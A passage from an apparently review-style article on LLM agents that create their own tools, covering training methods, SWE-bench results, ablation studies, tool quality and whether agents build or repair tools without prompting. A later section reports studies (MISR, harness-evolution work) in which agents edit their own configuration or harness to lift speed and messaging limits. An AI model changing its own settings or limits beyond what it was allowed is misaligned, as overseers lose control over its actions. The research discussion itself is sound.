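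In half of the training exercises, the model builds a tool. It sees four solved examples of a task and writes a Python function and a short description of its name and inputs. A recent copy of the same model then tries to answer 16 harder questions with the tool. The reward is r = r_format + r_eval, where r_format is 0.5 if the code and the description match and 0 otherwise, and r_eval is the fraction of the 16 questions answered correctly. A separate model also scores the quality of the code and the description. Because the test questions are harder than the examples, a function that only fits the examples gets little reward.

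In the other half, the model has to use a tool to answer a question. It sees only the tool's description, not its code, and has up to five turns. The more turns a correct answer takes, the smaller the reward. If the description is vague, the model will call the tool wrongly and lose the reward.

Tam and colleagues trained a small model (4 billion parameters) on 13 kinds of puzzle, and it scored about 80% on 10 other kinds. The same model without the training scored 58.3% with a version of Cai and colleagues' method, and a model with 30 billion parameters scored 74.1%. The best method that relied on prompts alone was CRAFT, which retrieves tools from a library and scored 76.5% with the untrained small model.

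The tools also helped other models. A model with 350 million parameters scored 11.6% on the new puzzles by itself and 42.9% with tools from the small trained model. The 30-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher with the small trained model's tools (74.5%) than with its own (71.9%), so it seems that training can improve how well a model writes tools without making the model bigger.

It is less certain that joint training was the cause. Tam and colleagues report that a separately trained writer and user scored only 58.9% on the new puzzles, compared with 68.8% for a model trained only to write tools. But the writer in that pair came from a different training run and had scored just 59.4% before it was paired with the trained user, so the pair started with a weak writer. Joint training without the separate quality score reached 67.8%, no better than training on writing alone. The complete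 method reached 78.3% in this comparison, which suggests that the quality score mattered at least as much as the joint training.

The designers again decided when to make a tool, and that decision shaped what the model could learn. Every building exercise requires a tool, and an answer earns credit only if the model gets it by calling one. Tam and colleagues did this to stop the model from skipping the tool and reasoning in words, so the model is never rewarded for recognising that a question is easy enough to answer directly. In the terms of the previous section, training acted as an outer loop that made the model more competent on its first attempt at a new kind of puzzle, but it did not teach the model to judge when a tool is worth making.

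### Asking the agent after every step

Live-SWE-agent leaves more of that judgement to the model. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines that repairs software using only shell commands, and changes only the text the model receives. The opening instructions explain how to write a tool as a Python script and run it. After nearly every command, the harness also prompts the model to reflect on its work so far and decide whether a new tool would help.

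Some of the resulting tools were general. One agent wrote an editing tool that printed a warning when the text to be replaced wasn't in the file. The standard command for replacing text, "sed", reports success in that case, so an agent may continue as if it had made the change. Other tools suited a single problem. An agent repairing software for a library catalogue wrote a script to display records stored in MARC, a specialised format that is hard to read directly.

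Xia and colleagues tested Live-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and ran further tests on a random 50 of those problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first with the original harness and then with Live-SWE-agent.

| Model | All 500 problems | Subset of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | not reported | 44 → 14 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8 → 63.0 | 60 → 58 |
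| GPT-5 | 65.0 → 68.4 | 60 → 68 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6 → 75.4 | 62 → 76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 → 77.4 | not reported |

On the full benchmark, every model improved by three to five percentage points, and the cost per problem changed by at most 12 cents. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of the problems with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. SWE-agent, a harness of nearly 7,000 lines with editing tools made by people, solved 43.6% with the same model. Live-SWE-agent's best scores on both benchmarks were records in November 2025.

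GPT-5-Nano, the weakest model, did much worse when asked to make tools. It showed no understanding of what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. GPT-5-Mini's score also fell two points on the 50-problem subset, but that is only one problem, and its score rose on the full benchmark. The claim that tool making harms weaker models therefore rests mainly on GPT-5-Nano, whose drop is too large to be explained by the choice of problems.

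Xia and colleagues describe Live-SWE-agent as evolving while it works, but it discards its tools after each problem, so by the distinctions in the previous section it is improvising. Earlier systems such as the Darwin-Gödel Machine rewrite their own harness and keep the changes, at a cost of about $22,000 for one run. On 60 problems used to compare such systems, Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0% without that preparation, while the best of the earlier systems solved 56.7%.

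The model made real choices, but within limits. The opening instructions include the line "You should at least create a simple edit tool", so the first tool was the designers' idea. The agent wrote about three tools per problem on average, and it chose what the others would do. Even for those, the harness had just prompted it to consider whether a tool would help, adding that the availability of basic commands was no reason not to make one. This setup therefore doesn't show whether an agent would consider making a tool unprompted.

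Asking the model to reflect after each step seems to have had a large effect. On the 50 problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% with the original harness, 64% with only the opening instructions about tools, and 76% with both the instructions and the repeated request to reflect. The last two scores differ by 12 points, or six problems, and each has a standard error of six to seven points. The overall benefit was also larger on this subset (14 points) than on the full benchmark (4.8 points), so the effect of reflection may be smaller than it looks.

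It is also unclear why reflection helped. The agent made 2.92 tools per problem without the repeated question and 3.28 with it, a small increase for such a large difference in results. Xia and colleagues think the question led to tools better suited to each problem. But the agent may have benefited from stopping to review its work, whether or not it then made a tool. A version that asked the agent to reflect without mentioning tools would help separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

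## Controlled tests of whether self-made tools help

Live-SWE-agent's gain could have come from its tools or from pausing to review its work. Results from most tool-making systems are similarly unclear, because turning on tool making usually changes several other things. In experiments that hold those other things fixed, self-made tools add little when the agent already has what it needs. They help much more when the agent would otherwise have no suitable tool, and a weak model can also gain from tools that a stronger one made.

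### What else changes when an agent makes tools

Suppose a model gets 40% of the tables in a scanned report right when asked to copy them out in a single answer, and 70% when a developer sets it up as an agent that must write a parser. The improvement may come from the parser, but the agent also works in a loop that returns its errors, calls the model twenty times instead of once, and has instructions that encourage it to use tools. A fair test would compare it with an agent that has the same loop, number of calls and instructions but writes no parser.

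The harness alone can change a score a lot. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested web agents, which complete tasks on websites, in three published harnesses. Without added tools, GPT-5 completed 36.5% of tasks in one harness and 52.9% in another. That 16-point gap is larger than the average effect of any set of tools on GPT-5 in their experiments.

An apparent benefit of tools can also come from extra attempts. TroVE, a system from 2024, solves mathematics problems by writing Python programs. It makes 15 attempts at each problem: five in plain code, five that add a new function to a shared library, and five that use functions already in the library. It then chooses the most common answer. TroVE's creators reported 20% accuracy with CodeLlama 7B, a small model from 2023, compared with 12% for plain code. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn,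 Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave plain code 15 attempts too, and its accuracy reached 24%. Right answers match each other more often than wrong ones do, so voting over many attempts helps even without a library.

Sesterhenn and colleagues also found that TroVE's code did not choose among its answers as its paper described. TroVE scored 25% after they fixed this. Its lead in their comparison was one point instead of the original eight, and the one-point lead was not statistically significant. The model is too old for the scores to matter now, but the flaw in the original comparison would make results misleading with any model.

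*Is This LLM Library Learning?* reports results for LEGO-Prover, the lemma-storing system, with newer models. With OpenAI's o3-mini, LEGO-Prover solved 27.8% of a sample of problems, while a simpler method without a library solved 19.4%. But LEGO-Prover cost about 13 times as much to run, and at roughly equal cost it solved only 15.3%. The sample was a tenth of the test set, so these figures are rough. The result also depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B on the full test set, LEGO-Prover kept a clear lead at equal cost (15.7% against 8.2%). Even there, it hardly reused its lemmas. Of the 721 it retrieved in successful attempts, at most four appeared in more than one proof.

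The paper also distinguishes tools that help with one problem from tools that belong in a reusable library. A tool that suits only one problem is a way of using more computation on that problem, and it becomes part of a useful library only if a later problem needs it. The invented agent's parser could be worth writing for its 200 reports even if nobody ever used it again. Whether making a tool helps with the present task should therefore be tested separately from whether keeping it helps afterwards.

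### Making a tool and throwing it away

Suppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Tool-Creating LLM Agents Gain Little from Keeping Their Tools*, use a simple ablation to separate the effect of making tools from the effect of keeping them. One version of the agent makes tools and keeps them for later tasks, while the other makes them in the same way but discards them. If the benefit comes from a growing library, the first version should do better.

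The comparison covered four models and several ways of finding stored tools, such as searching by meaning or following the dependencies between tools. It used two benchmarks: BigCodeBench-Hard, which has 148 programming tasks, and τ²-airline, which has 50 tasks in which an agent handles an airline's customer requests. Across ten comparisons, keeping the tools changed the score by a median of +0.4 points and a mean of −0.4, with a range from −9.5 to +6.0. None of the comparisons tested for significance showed a reliable effect (p ≥ 0.09).

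They also broke down the benefit of tool making as a whole. Let D be the score when the model answers directly, H its score in the agent harness, I its score when the harness also includes an instruction to use its tools, C its score when it creates tools and discards them, and K its score when it keeps them. The total gain is then

K − D = (H − D) + (I − H) + (C − I) + (K − C).

On τ²-airline, C scored 18 points higher than D. The harness accounted for 10 of those points, the instruction for 6 and tool creation for 2. An experimenter who compared only C with D would have credited tool creation with all 18 points, nine times its measured effect. The split could change if the parts were added in a different order, because an instruction to use tools may raise the score more in a good harness than in a poor one.

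These benchmarks are small. On 50 tasks, each task is worth two points. The margin of error for one comparison is about 1.96 × √(d/n), where n is the number of tasks and d is the share of them that only one of the two versions solves. If d is a fifth, the margin is about 7 points for 148 tasks and 12 points for 50. A single comparison could therefore easily miss a real benefit of five points, and the range from −9.5 to +6.0 is about what chance would produce. The ten results are more convincing together because they centre on zero, though they share tasks, so they are not independent. They make a large general benefit from keeping tools unlikely on these two benchmarks, but a benefit of two or three points would be hard to detect.

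The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Answers in BigCodeBench-Hard are already code, so writing a helper function first adds little, and all eight versions of the agent scored within two points of each other. In τ²-airline, the agent already has tools for looking up and changing bookings. Neither benchmark resembles the fulfilment-centre system, where the same 44 decision points recur with every alarm and a stored tool also saves time. Suppa and Kopčan conclude that making tools gets agents to use capabilities they already have and does not build up a reusable memory. That fits their results, but it may not hold for highly repetitive work.

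### An instruction to keep trying

If an instruction to use tools can account for six points, it might also explain gains that researchers attribute to memory. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (Hwang, Xuan and Kim, 2026) tested this possibility. A tool graph memory records the order in which successful runs used tools, and suggests the next tool from that record. The agents used tools supplied by the benchmark rather than making their own, so the study addresses the related claim that agents do better because they remember how tools worked before.

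One memory system, H-EPM, significantly improved results in only 4 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. On the ToolSandbox benchmark, it used 2.7 times as many model calls as an agent without memory. Hwang and colleagues then tested the components of H-EPM on three models. The table gives the models' average scores on 207 ToolSandbox scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Mistral Small 3.2 | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma 4 E4B |
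|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.545 | 0.579 | 0.588 |
| H-EPM | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.554 |
| H-EPM with random suggestions | 0.571 | 0.663 | 0.553 |
| H-EPM with no suggestions | 0.602 | 0.633 | 0.598 |
| H-EPM with the correct tool always suggested | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.666 |
| No memory, but an instruction to keep trying | 0.594 | 0.645 | 0.621 |

The instruction in the last row told the agent not to answer or give up until it had tried the available tools. It beat H-EPM on two of the three models, came within 0.01 of it on the third, and required almost no extra model calls. Random suggestions beat H-EPM's on gpt-oss-20b and did about as well on Gemma, so the memory's content can't explain most of the gain. In scenarios that went from failure to success under H-EPM, agents made about twice as many tool calls as before, which suggests that the system helped mainly by getting them to keep trying.

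H-EPM's gain on gpt-oss-20b and the instruction's gain on Mistral Small were not statistically significant. The three models are also small, open-weight ones, but H-EPM barely changed the scores of two stronger models either. GPT-4.1 went from 0.724 to 0.725 and GPT-5.1 from 0.701 to 0.702.

Persistence can also raise a score without making an agent better. Some ToolSandbox scenarios withhold a tool that the task requires, and the agent is supposed to recognise that it can't finish. Hwang and colleagues read through the scenarios where H-EPM had improved Mistral Small's results. In about a fifth of the decisive turns, the agent had followed a wrong suggestion in one of these impossible scenarios. The scoring did not penalise harmless but irrelevant calls, so these runs still counted as successes, and an agent that correctly stopped would have gained nothing by it.

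Many runs failed even when the correct next tool was always suggested, most often because the agent gave up without calling a tool. Written lessons drawn from the same past runs helped more than the tool graph in most settings, with almost no extra model calls.

### When the agent has almost no tools

*Mem2Evolve* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) appears to give the opposite result. The system splits a task into steps, looks for a stored tool that suits each step, and writes a new one if nothing fits. The complete system scored 76.31 on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that can involve searching the web or working with documents and video. Without tool creation, it scored 21.69.

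Most of that drop probably occurred only because the agent lacked suitable tools. Mem2Evolve starts with only web search, so without tool creation it cannot, for example, transcribe a video's audio. A plain agent loop with the same model, GPT-5-chat, scored 18.47, so Mem2Evolve's planning and memory added only about three points without tool creation.

The other benchmarks support this interpretation. Removing tool creation lowered scores by 0.15 to 2.1 points on five of them: online shopping, travel planning, simulated household tasks and two sets of questions about Wikipedia articles. On two sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, the agent solved three fewer problems in one set and four fewer in the other. GAIA alone accounts for about two-thirds of the average drop across all eight benchmarks.

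To show that it matters who makes the tools, the experiment would need a version with a good set of ready-made tools and no ability to create more. The nearest comparison in the paper is OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial research agent. Cheng and colleagues quote its GAIA score as 67.36. Because it runs on a different model, the nine-point difference is little evidence about self-made tools, but the result shows that a product with built-in tools can reach most of the tool-making agent's score. A second useful control would be an agent with a shell, which could write throwaway scripts without a dedicated system for making and storing tools.

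The same difficulty affects *OpenSage* (2026), which presents a framework for building agents that program their own tools. The paper sets out to measure what the tools contribute on 300 computer-security tasks. It reports that the supplied toolkit would be unusable in practice without the parts of the system that create and manage tools, so it assesses the toolkit and tool creation together. If agents do poorly without both, the cause could be the absence of either one.

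Still, Mem2Evolve started from web search and wrote tools that raised its score from about 20% to over 75%. This ability is important where nobody has supplied the right tools, as on the invented agent's offline machine. The result conflicts less with Suppa and Kopčan's than it appears to from the numbers, because their airline agent already had the tools it needed.

Another of Mem2Evolve's ablations removed "tool memory", which lowered the GAIA score from 76.31 to 67.47. Despite its name, this memory appears to hold lessons from earlier attempts to build and debug tools, while the tools themselves are in a separate store that none of the ablations removed. So the result supports keeping notes on how to make tools, but doesn't show whether the finished tools are worth keeping.

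The scores also seem to use different averages. The complete system's 76.31 is the mean of its scores on GAIA's three levels of difficulty, whereas 67.47 and 21.69 match 112 and 36 correct answers out of 166. As a share of all questions, the complete system's score would be about 80, so both drops are probably a few points larger than reported. Cheng and colleagues report no repeated runs for these ablations. A loss of about 20 correct answers is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the losses of three and four mathematics problems might be.

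### The quality of the tools

Self-made tools might add little because tools in general don't help much, or because the ones agents make are poor. There is plenty of evidence that many are poor. *Is This LLM Library Learning?* prints three functions drawn at random from TroVE's final libraries. One, "is_cube", should test whether a number is a perfect cube, but it tests whether the number equals its own cube, so it would reject 8 and 27.

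TroVE's models were small, but the tools that GPT-5-chat wrote for Mem2Evolve often failed at first too. On GAIA, 32.7% of new tools passed the system's own tests on the first attempt when the model had no lessons from earlier tool making, and 51.0% passed when it had them. The lessons also reduced the average number of repair rounds from 1.45 to 0.94. A model also wrote the tests, so a tool that passed was not necessarily correct.

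A tool that runs may still not help an agent complete its task. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that gives an agent a description of what a task requires but no specification for the tool. The agent has to design the tool's interface (the names and types of its inputs and outputs) and then write the code. The benchmark scores these stages separately so that researchers can trace a failure to its cause. An agent using Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, scored 0.892 for whether its tools ran and 0.801 for how well their interfaces matched the intended ones, but its success rate on the tasks was 0.495.

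Small early mistakes caused larger failures later. In the invented example, the parser might save a column as "total" when the next script expects "amount". Both programs would run, but the final spreadsheet would have an empty column. The chance of such a mistake grows with the number of calls. If a task needs five calls and each has a 90% chance of being right, all five are right only 59% of the time. Even the strongest models that Xia, Hu and colleagues tested had trouble getting both the interface and the code right in one attempt. Most of the systems described earlier let the model test and repair its tools, which should catch some of these errors, but only those the tests expose.

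Other defects appear only as a library grows. In *EvolveTool-Bench*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) argue that judging tool-making agents by completed tasks is like judging a software engineer only by whether the code runs. An agent could complete every task and still leave behind six nearly identical parsers. It could also cause a regression, a change that breaks something that used to work. For instance, if it adjusts its parser for a new folder with narrow columns, the parser may start splitting columns in the old reports.

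Their benchmark tests for such problems in work with proprietary data formats, online services and numerical computation. The agent works through sessions of 11 tasks, including some that check whether earlier abilities still work and others designed to break the tools with awkward inputs. The benchmark then scores each tool's quality and measures the whole library in six ways. An experiment like Suppa and Kopčan's could use such measures to find out whether keeping old tools fails to help because agents don't need them or because the tools have stopped working.

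### Who makes the tool and who uses it

Well-made tools do help, as we would expect if quality is the problem. Lou and colleagues compared five models with and without tools in three harnesses. People had supplied the tools in one harness, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o had written them in advance in the other two. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, first without tools and then with them.

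| User of the tools | Tools by people (Hybrid-Agent) | Tools by GPT-5-mini (WALT) | Tools by GPT-4o (SkillWeaver) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5 → 49.9 | 52.9 → 50.9 | 39.2 → 37.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3 → 38.9 | 46.2 → 46.0 | 26.0 → 27.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2 → 42.7 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 32.8 → 30.4 |
| Mistral Large | 16.6 → 31.2 | 35.3 → 40.2 | 23.6 → 22.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1 → 22.5 | 24.4 → 28.6 | 11.0 → 13.1 |

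Human-supplied tools raised every model's score by at least 12 points. Model-written tools consistently helped only models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. GPT-5-mini's tools helped the three models that scored below it when no model had tools. GPT-5-nano was the only model that GPT-4o's tools helped on both of the benchmarks Lou and colleagues used. Lou and colleagues describe this as passing capability down from a stronger model to a weaker one. The 2023 setup in which GPT-4 wrote functions for GPT-3.5 Turbo fits this pattern.

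The main text of the paper reports no significance tests. By the formula above, with about 760 tasks and the same assumption about d, the margin of error is around three points. The gains from human-made tools far exceed this margin, and the gains of four to five points that Mistral Large and GPT-5-nano got from GPT-5-mini's tools also exceed it. But GPT-5's losses and Grok's gain of 2.1 points are within it. The claim that model-made tools harm the stronger models that use them is therefore much less certain than the claim that the tools don't help those models.

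The table also can't isolate the effect of human versus model authorship, because the tool sets differ in other ways. Hybrid-Agent's human-made tools send requests directly to each website's own software, while the other two sets mostly automate what a user would do in a browser. Hybrid-Agent also has far more tools, with an average of 437 per website, compared with 88 for SkillWeaver and 8 for WALT. And it had the lowest scores without tools, which left more room for improvement. Even with tools, GPT-5 did slightly worse in Hybrid-Agent's harness than it did in WALT's without them.

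SkillWeaver did poorly partly because it turns long successful runs into tools, many of which suit only one narrow job, such as finding products and marking them as on sale. The agents never called a large share of its tools. Lou and colleagues recommend short, predictable tools that an agent can combine, leaving the agent to decide what to do as the page changes. They also found that GPT-5 did better when they rewrote SkillWeaver's tools as plain-language instructions. Tools generally increased the amount of text the models had to process, and only WALT's small set reduced the number of steps per task.

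The most relevant cases for agents that write their own tools are those in which the same model makes and uses the tools. Lou and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 each write tools for one website in SkillWeaver and another in WALT, then tested the tools with different models as users. With its own tools, GPT-5's score rose from 43.4% to 44.5% on the first website and from 47.4% to 48.2% on the second, a difference of one or two tasks each time. GPT-5-mini gained 4.4 points from its own tools on the first website and lost 5.3 on the second. With so few tasks per website, these results are compatible with no effect or a modest one in either direction.

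GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. A stronger model should write better tools but also need them less, so the result could move either way. GPT-5 was the only model whose tools raised the score of every model that used them, including its own, on both websites. Tools written by the two weaker models lowered GPT-5's score on both. A newer model might therefore avoid the harm from poor tools but still gain only a little from tools it didn't need.

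## Whether agents build tools without being told to

An agent may be able to write a good parser and still never write one unless somebody asks. The skill is an ability, and using it unprompted is a propensity. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, express the gap between the two as a ratio:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (full score − random score).

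The full score is what the agent would get if it used all the ability it shows on separate subtasks. In one task, an agent builds the tallest two-block tower it can from blocks that it can measure only roughly. If random choices give 15 cm, full use of its ability would give 17 cm, and the agent builds 16 cm, its ratio is 0.5 because it achieved half of the possible gain over random choices. Most of the eight models tested in early 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat.

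Most tool benchmarks measure how well agents can use or make tools. Many give the agent its tools, and others, such as *Tool-Genesis* by Xia and colleagues, require it to make some. *EscapeBench* (2024) tests improvised tools and crafting in 36 escape-room games, but players of such games already know to try combining the objects they find. Prior knowledge also helped Voyager, since GPT-4 already knew a lot about Minecraft. Live-SWE-agent's harness prompts the agent about tools after nearly every command. A test of whether agents build tools without being told to needs a task that the agent can finish without a tool, in a setting where it can't rely on prior knowledge to decide which tool to build.

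### A game in which building is optional

*LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) introduces a game to test whether agents build tools without being told to. The game is named after the site of the earliest documented human tool use. The player has to open n locked doors within a fixed number of actions. Searching a door takes one action and yields a key to a random door, possibly a duplicate, and a shard of one of two to four types. Using a key or combining two shards also takes one action. One particular pair of shards makes a machine that produces the key to any door it is used on. The instructions list combining as a possible action but don't mention a machine.

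The number of actions allowed is

B = ⌊1.2(nHₙ + n)⌋, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

Finding all n keys by searching takes nHₙ searches on average, and opening the doors takes n more actions. For nine doors, H₉ is about 2.83, so the average is 25.5 + 9 = 34.5 actions. The budget is 1.2 times that, rounded down to 41. A player who only searches will finish within the budget about 80% of the time. With two types of shard, a player who builds the machine needs about 22 actions on average: three searches to find both shards, one action to combine them, and at most 18 to get and use the keys. With four types, the average is about 30. Building is therefore better in both cases, at least for a player who knows the machine exists.

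The game gives every object a random name to stop models from relying on prior knowledge. When the names were pronounceable nonsense words, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a fantasy game around them, including a "rune-sphere" that reset the vault. It lost track of its possessions and won none of 40 games when the names were random strings of letters and digits. Single letters caused neither problem, so the main experiments used those.

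### How success can hide a fall in tool building

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues split success into parts. Let C be the probability that the agent at some point holds the right shards, R the probability that it builds the machine once it holds them, and E the probability that it wins once it has built the machine. They call these curiosity, recognition and efficiency. An agent can't build the machine without the shards, so the probability of building it is C × R, and the probability of building it and winning is C × R × E. The agent can also win without the machine, with probability G. Every win is of one kind or the other, so the overall probability of success is

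S = CRE + G.

Suppose two models both have C = 0.8 and E = 0.9. The weaker model has R = 0.5 and G = 0.3, so S = 0.36 + 0.3 = 0.66. The stronger model rarely builds the machine but is good at searching, with R = 0.1 and G = 0.7, so S = 0.072 + 0.7 ≈ 0.77. A benchmark that reports only S would show the improvement but not the four-fifths drop in recognition.

Something similar happened in the game. Each model played 180 times, 20 times in each of nine settings. Larger models generally won more often, but Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and Qwen3.5 27B built it less often than the 4B version (B means billions of parameters). Curiosity and efficiency mostly rose with size, so these drops came from lower recognition. The name "curiosity" overstates what C measures, however, because an agent looking only for keys will also pick up shards along the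 way.

In a longer version of the game, the agent has to combine shards into an intermediate part before it can make the machine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus made the intermediate part much less often than Haiku, but once they had it, they made the machine about as often. The difference therefore came mainly from whether the models tried combining anything at all, though the few Sonnet and Opus runs that made the part may have been the ones most likely to keep building anyway.

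The decline in tool building with model size doesn't extend to the weakest models. The smallest Qwen3.5 model and all three models from the older Qwen2.5 family built tools so rarely that Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues left them out of the main graphs. The trend therefore rests on three Claude models and three Qwen3.5 models.

### Long division with unlabelled tools

In a second experiment, the agent doesn't have to collect parts. It gets a long-division problem and between 4 and 20 tools with names such as "tool_k", each described only as an operation that "may or may not help". It can work out the answer without tools or try them, and it has enough tokens for either.

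In the actual runs, every tool returns "no result". The experimenters then score each run several times, each time treating a different tool as the working one and counting it as found if the agent called it before answering. An agent that tried two of eight tools would find the working tool in two of the eight scorings, for a recognition score of 0.25. Recognition is therefore roughly the share of unexplained tools that the agent tries. The agent doesn't build anything, and the measure is looser than the one in the door game.

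The table gives the results for Qwen3.5. For the last column, the prompt had one extra sentence saying that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem.

| Model size | Recognition | Tool calls per problem | Recognition with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.29 | 3.1 | 0.42 |
| 4B | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| 9B | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 27B | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

Without the added sentence, recognition fell steadily as models got larger, while the overall win rate rose from 0.46 for the smallest to 0.88 for the largest. The 2B model solved only 35 of 180 problems by hand, so it needed the tools. The 27B model solved 157 by hand and never called a tool in 154 runs.

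The added sentence raised the 27B model's recognition from 0.02 to 0.60, so the model was able to look for a tool but had lacked a reason to. But the sentence also gave away much of what the experiment was meant to test, because recognition in this setting consists mostly of realising that a useful tool might exist.

### Poor judgement or a sensible choice

Larger models may misjudge when a tool would help, or they may sensibly skip tools for work they can do without them. The second explanation fits Qwen3.5 27B on long division well, because it was prompted to act efficiently, had no assurance that the tools would be useful, and got most answers right without them.

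It doesn't fit Qwen3 32B, from the previous generation. That model solved none of its 180 problems by hand, so trying the tools could not have lowered its score, yet its recognition was 0.06. With the added sentence, recognition rose to 0.85. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues attribute such cases to overconfidence, but they base this on counts of tool calls and a reading of the logs. They suggest asking models to estimate their chance of succeeding by hand before they choose, which would test the explanation directly.

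The door game is harder to interpret because whether testing is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent thinks it is that combining shards does anything. With nine doors and two types of shard, the machine saves about twelve actions on average, and testing the only possible pair takes one, so the test is worth doing even at a one-in-ten chance of success. With four types, there are six pairs to test and the machine saves about five actions, so testing them all is worthwhile only at roughly even odds or better. The main results combine all nine settings, so they don't show whether larger models skipped testing when it took few actions, which would be a mistake, or only when it took many.

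In both experiments, the Qwen3.5 models also ran without their thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it acts, and agents were told to think briefly. With longer reasoning, agents might decide differently about whether to look for a better method.

With familiar, clearly labelled tools, models make the opposite mistake and use tools they don't need. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models optional tools for school-level mathematics problems. They counted a problem as easy for a model if it got the problem right at least half the time without tools. Six leading models averaged almost as many tool calls on easy problems (0.53) as on hard ones (0.58). With tools available, average accuracy rose from 16% to 46% on the hard problems and fell from 93% to 86% on the easy ones. Some of both changes would have happened anyway, because the same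 no-tool scores were used to sort the problems and as the baseline for comparison.

Zeng and colleagues avoided most of that difficulty with a finer measurement, in which models attempted each problem 1,024 times without tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it almost always got right without tools, but often made none on problems it almost always got wrong. It is hard to call this a sensible use of tools. Training may be part of the cause, since rewarding only correct final answers increased tool calls by up to 65%. Rewarding efficiency as well cut a 7B model's tool calls by two-thirds without reducing its accuracy.

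Instructions can change how often a model uses tools without making it better at choosing when to use them. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), telling models to use tools "only if necessary" made almost no difference. Stronger discouragement reduced tool use on hard tasks as well as easy ones, including where the tools were needed. The added sentence in the long-division experiment may also have changed only the frequency of tool use.

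I would expect a model that judged well to call tools more often on problems it was likely to fail, whatever the tools were named.

Agents overuse familiar tools and neglect unfamiliar ones, which suggests that habit plays a large part in whether they use a tool. However, leaving the tools alone was a reasonable choice for the agent that was best at solving the problems by hand.

### Repairing a tool or changing one's own settings

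An older set of tests, *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024), gave agents obstacles that they could remove by changing their tools or their own settings. In one task, agents had to solve a multiplication problem with a calculator script that multiplied the first number by itself. A script for decoding a message had a similar fault. In other tasks, the agent could not finish without editing a configuration file, because it was too slow or could send too few messages. The hints varied in how explicit they were about the need for a change and how to make it.

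Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired the calculator in all 10 attempts with the fullest hints, in 6 of 10 when the prompt explained how to edit the script but didn't mention a fault, and in none without hints. In a puzzle task, it changed its speed setting in all 10 attempts with the fullest hints and in none with weaker hints or no hints. It always succeeded when the whole task was to change that setting, so the edit was well within its ability. Without hints, it never made either change, even though a general prompt encouraged it to consider its limitations.

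These results are two years old, and much stronger models now exist. But recent work on agents that change their own settings often tells them to do so. The prompt in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) begins, "You are improving the agent harness that runs you." In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), agents given a similar assignment made sensible edits, such as allowing shell commands more time, but these rarely turned failures into successes. Most of the edits were records of fixes that a competent agent could have rediscovered during the task. These experiments measure how well agents adjust a harness after someone has decided it needs adjusting.

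An agent has to notice that a tool is faulty before it can repair it unprompted. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this more recently with six models on multi-step tasks, inserting one fault per run. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. The 58.8% overstates how often they detected the wrong value, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no inserted fault, partly because the tasks produce some real errors.

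Kraishan also compared reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their plan 10.4 points more often, and they recovered about equally well. More thinking therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will notice when a tool has failed. Adding an instruction to the prompt to check each result didn't help either.

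## Whether models can judge their own knowledge and act on it

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues suggested asking a model how likely it is to succeed without a tool before it decides whether to look for one. The answer would be useful only if it depended on the model's real chances, and a model can write a convincing answer that doesn't. Ackerman (2025) explains in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* that language models learn to imitate text that includes plenty of introspection, and that their training rewards plausible and pleasing replies. A model that writes "I doubt I can parse this table" may just be continuing the text as a careful person would.

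Psychologists can't ask animals how confident they are, so they test metacognition through the animals' choices. In one kind of experiment, an animal does a memory or perception task of varying difficulty and may skip any trial. If it mostly skips the trials it would have failed, it seems to have some measure of its own uncertainty. Other experiments test whether an animal can anticipate its own behaviour by letting it pick a tool or store food for later. How long an animal waits can also indicate its confidence. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) describes rats that wait longer for a food reward when they are more confident of their decision.

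### Two games that call for self-knowledge

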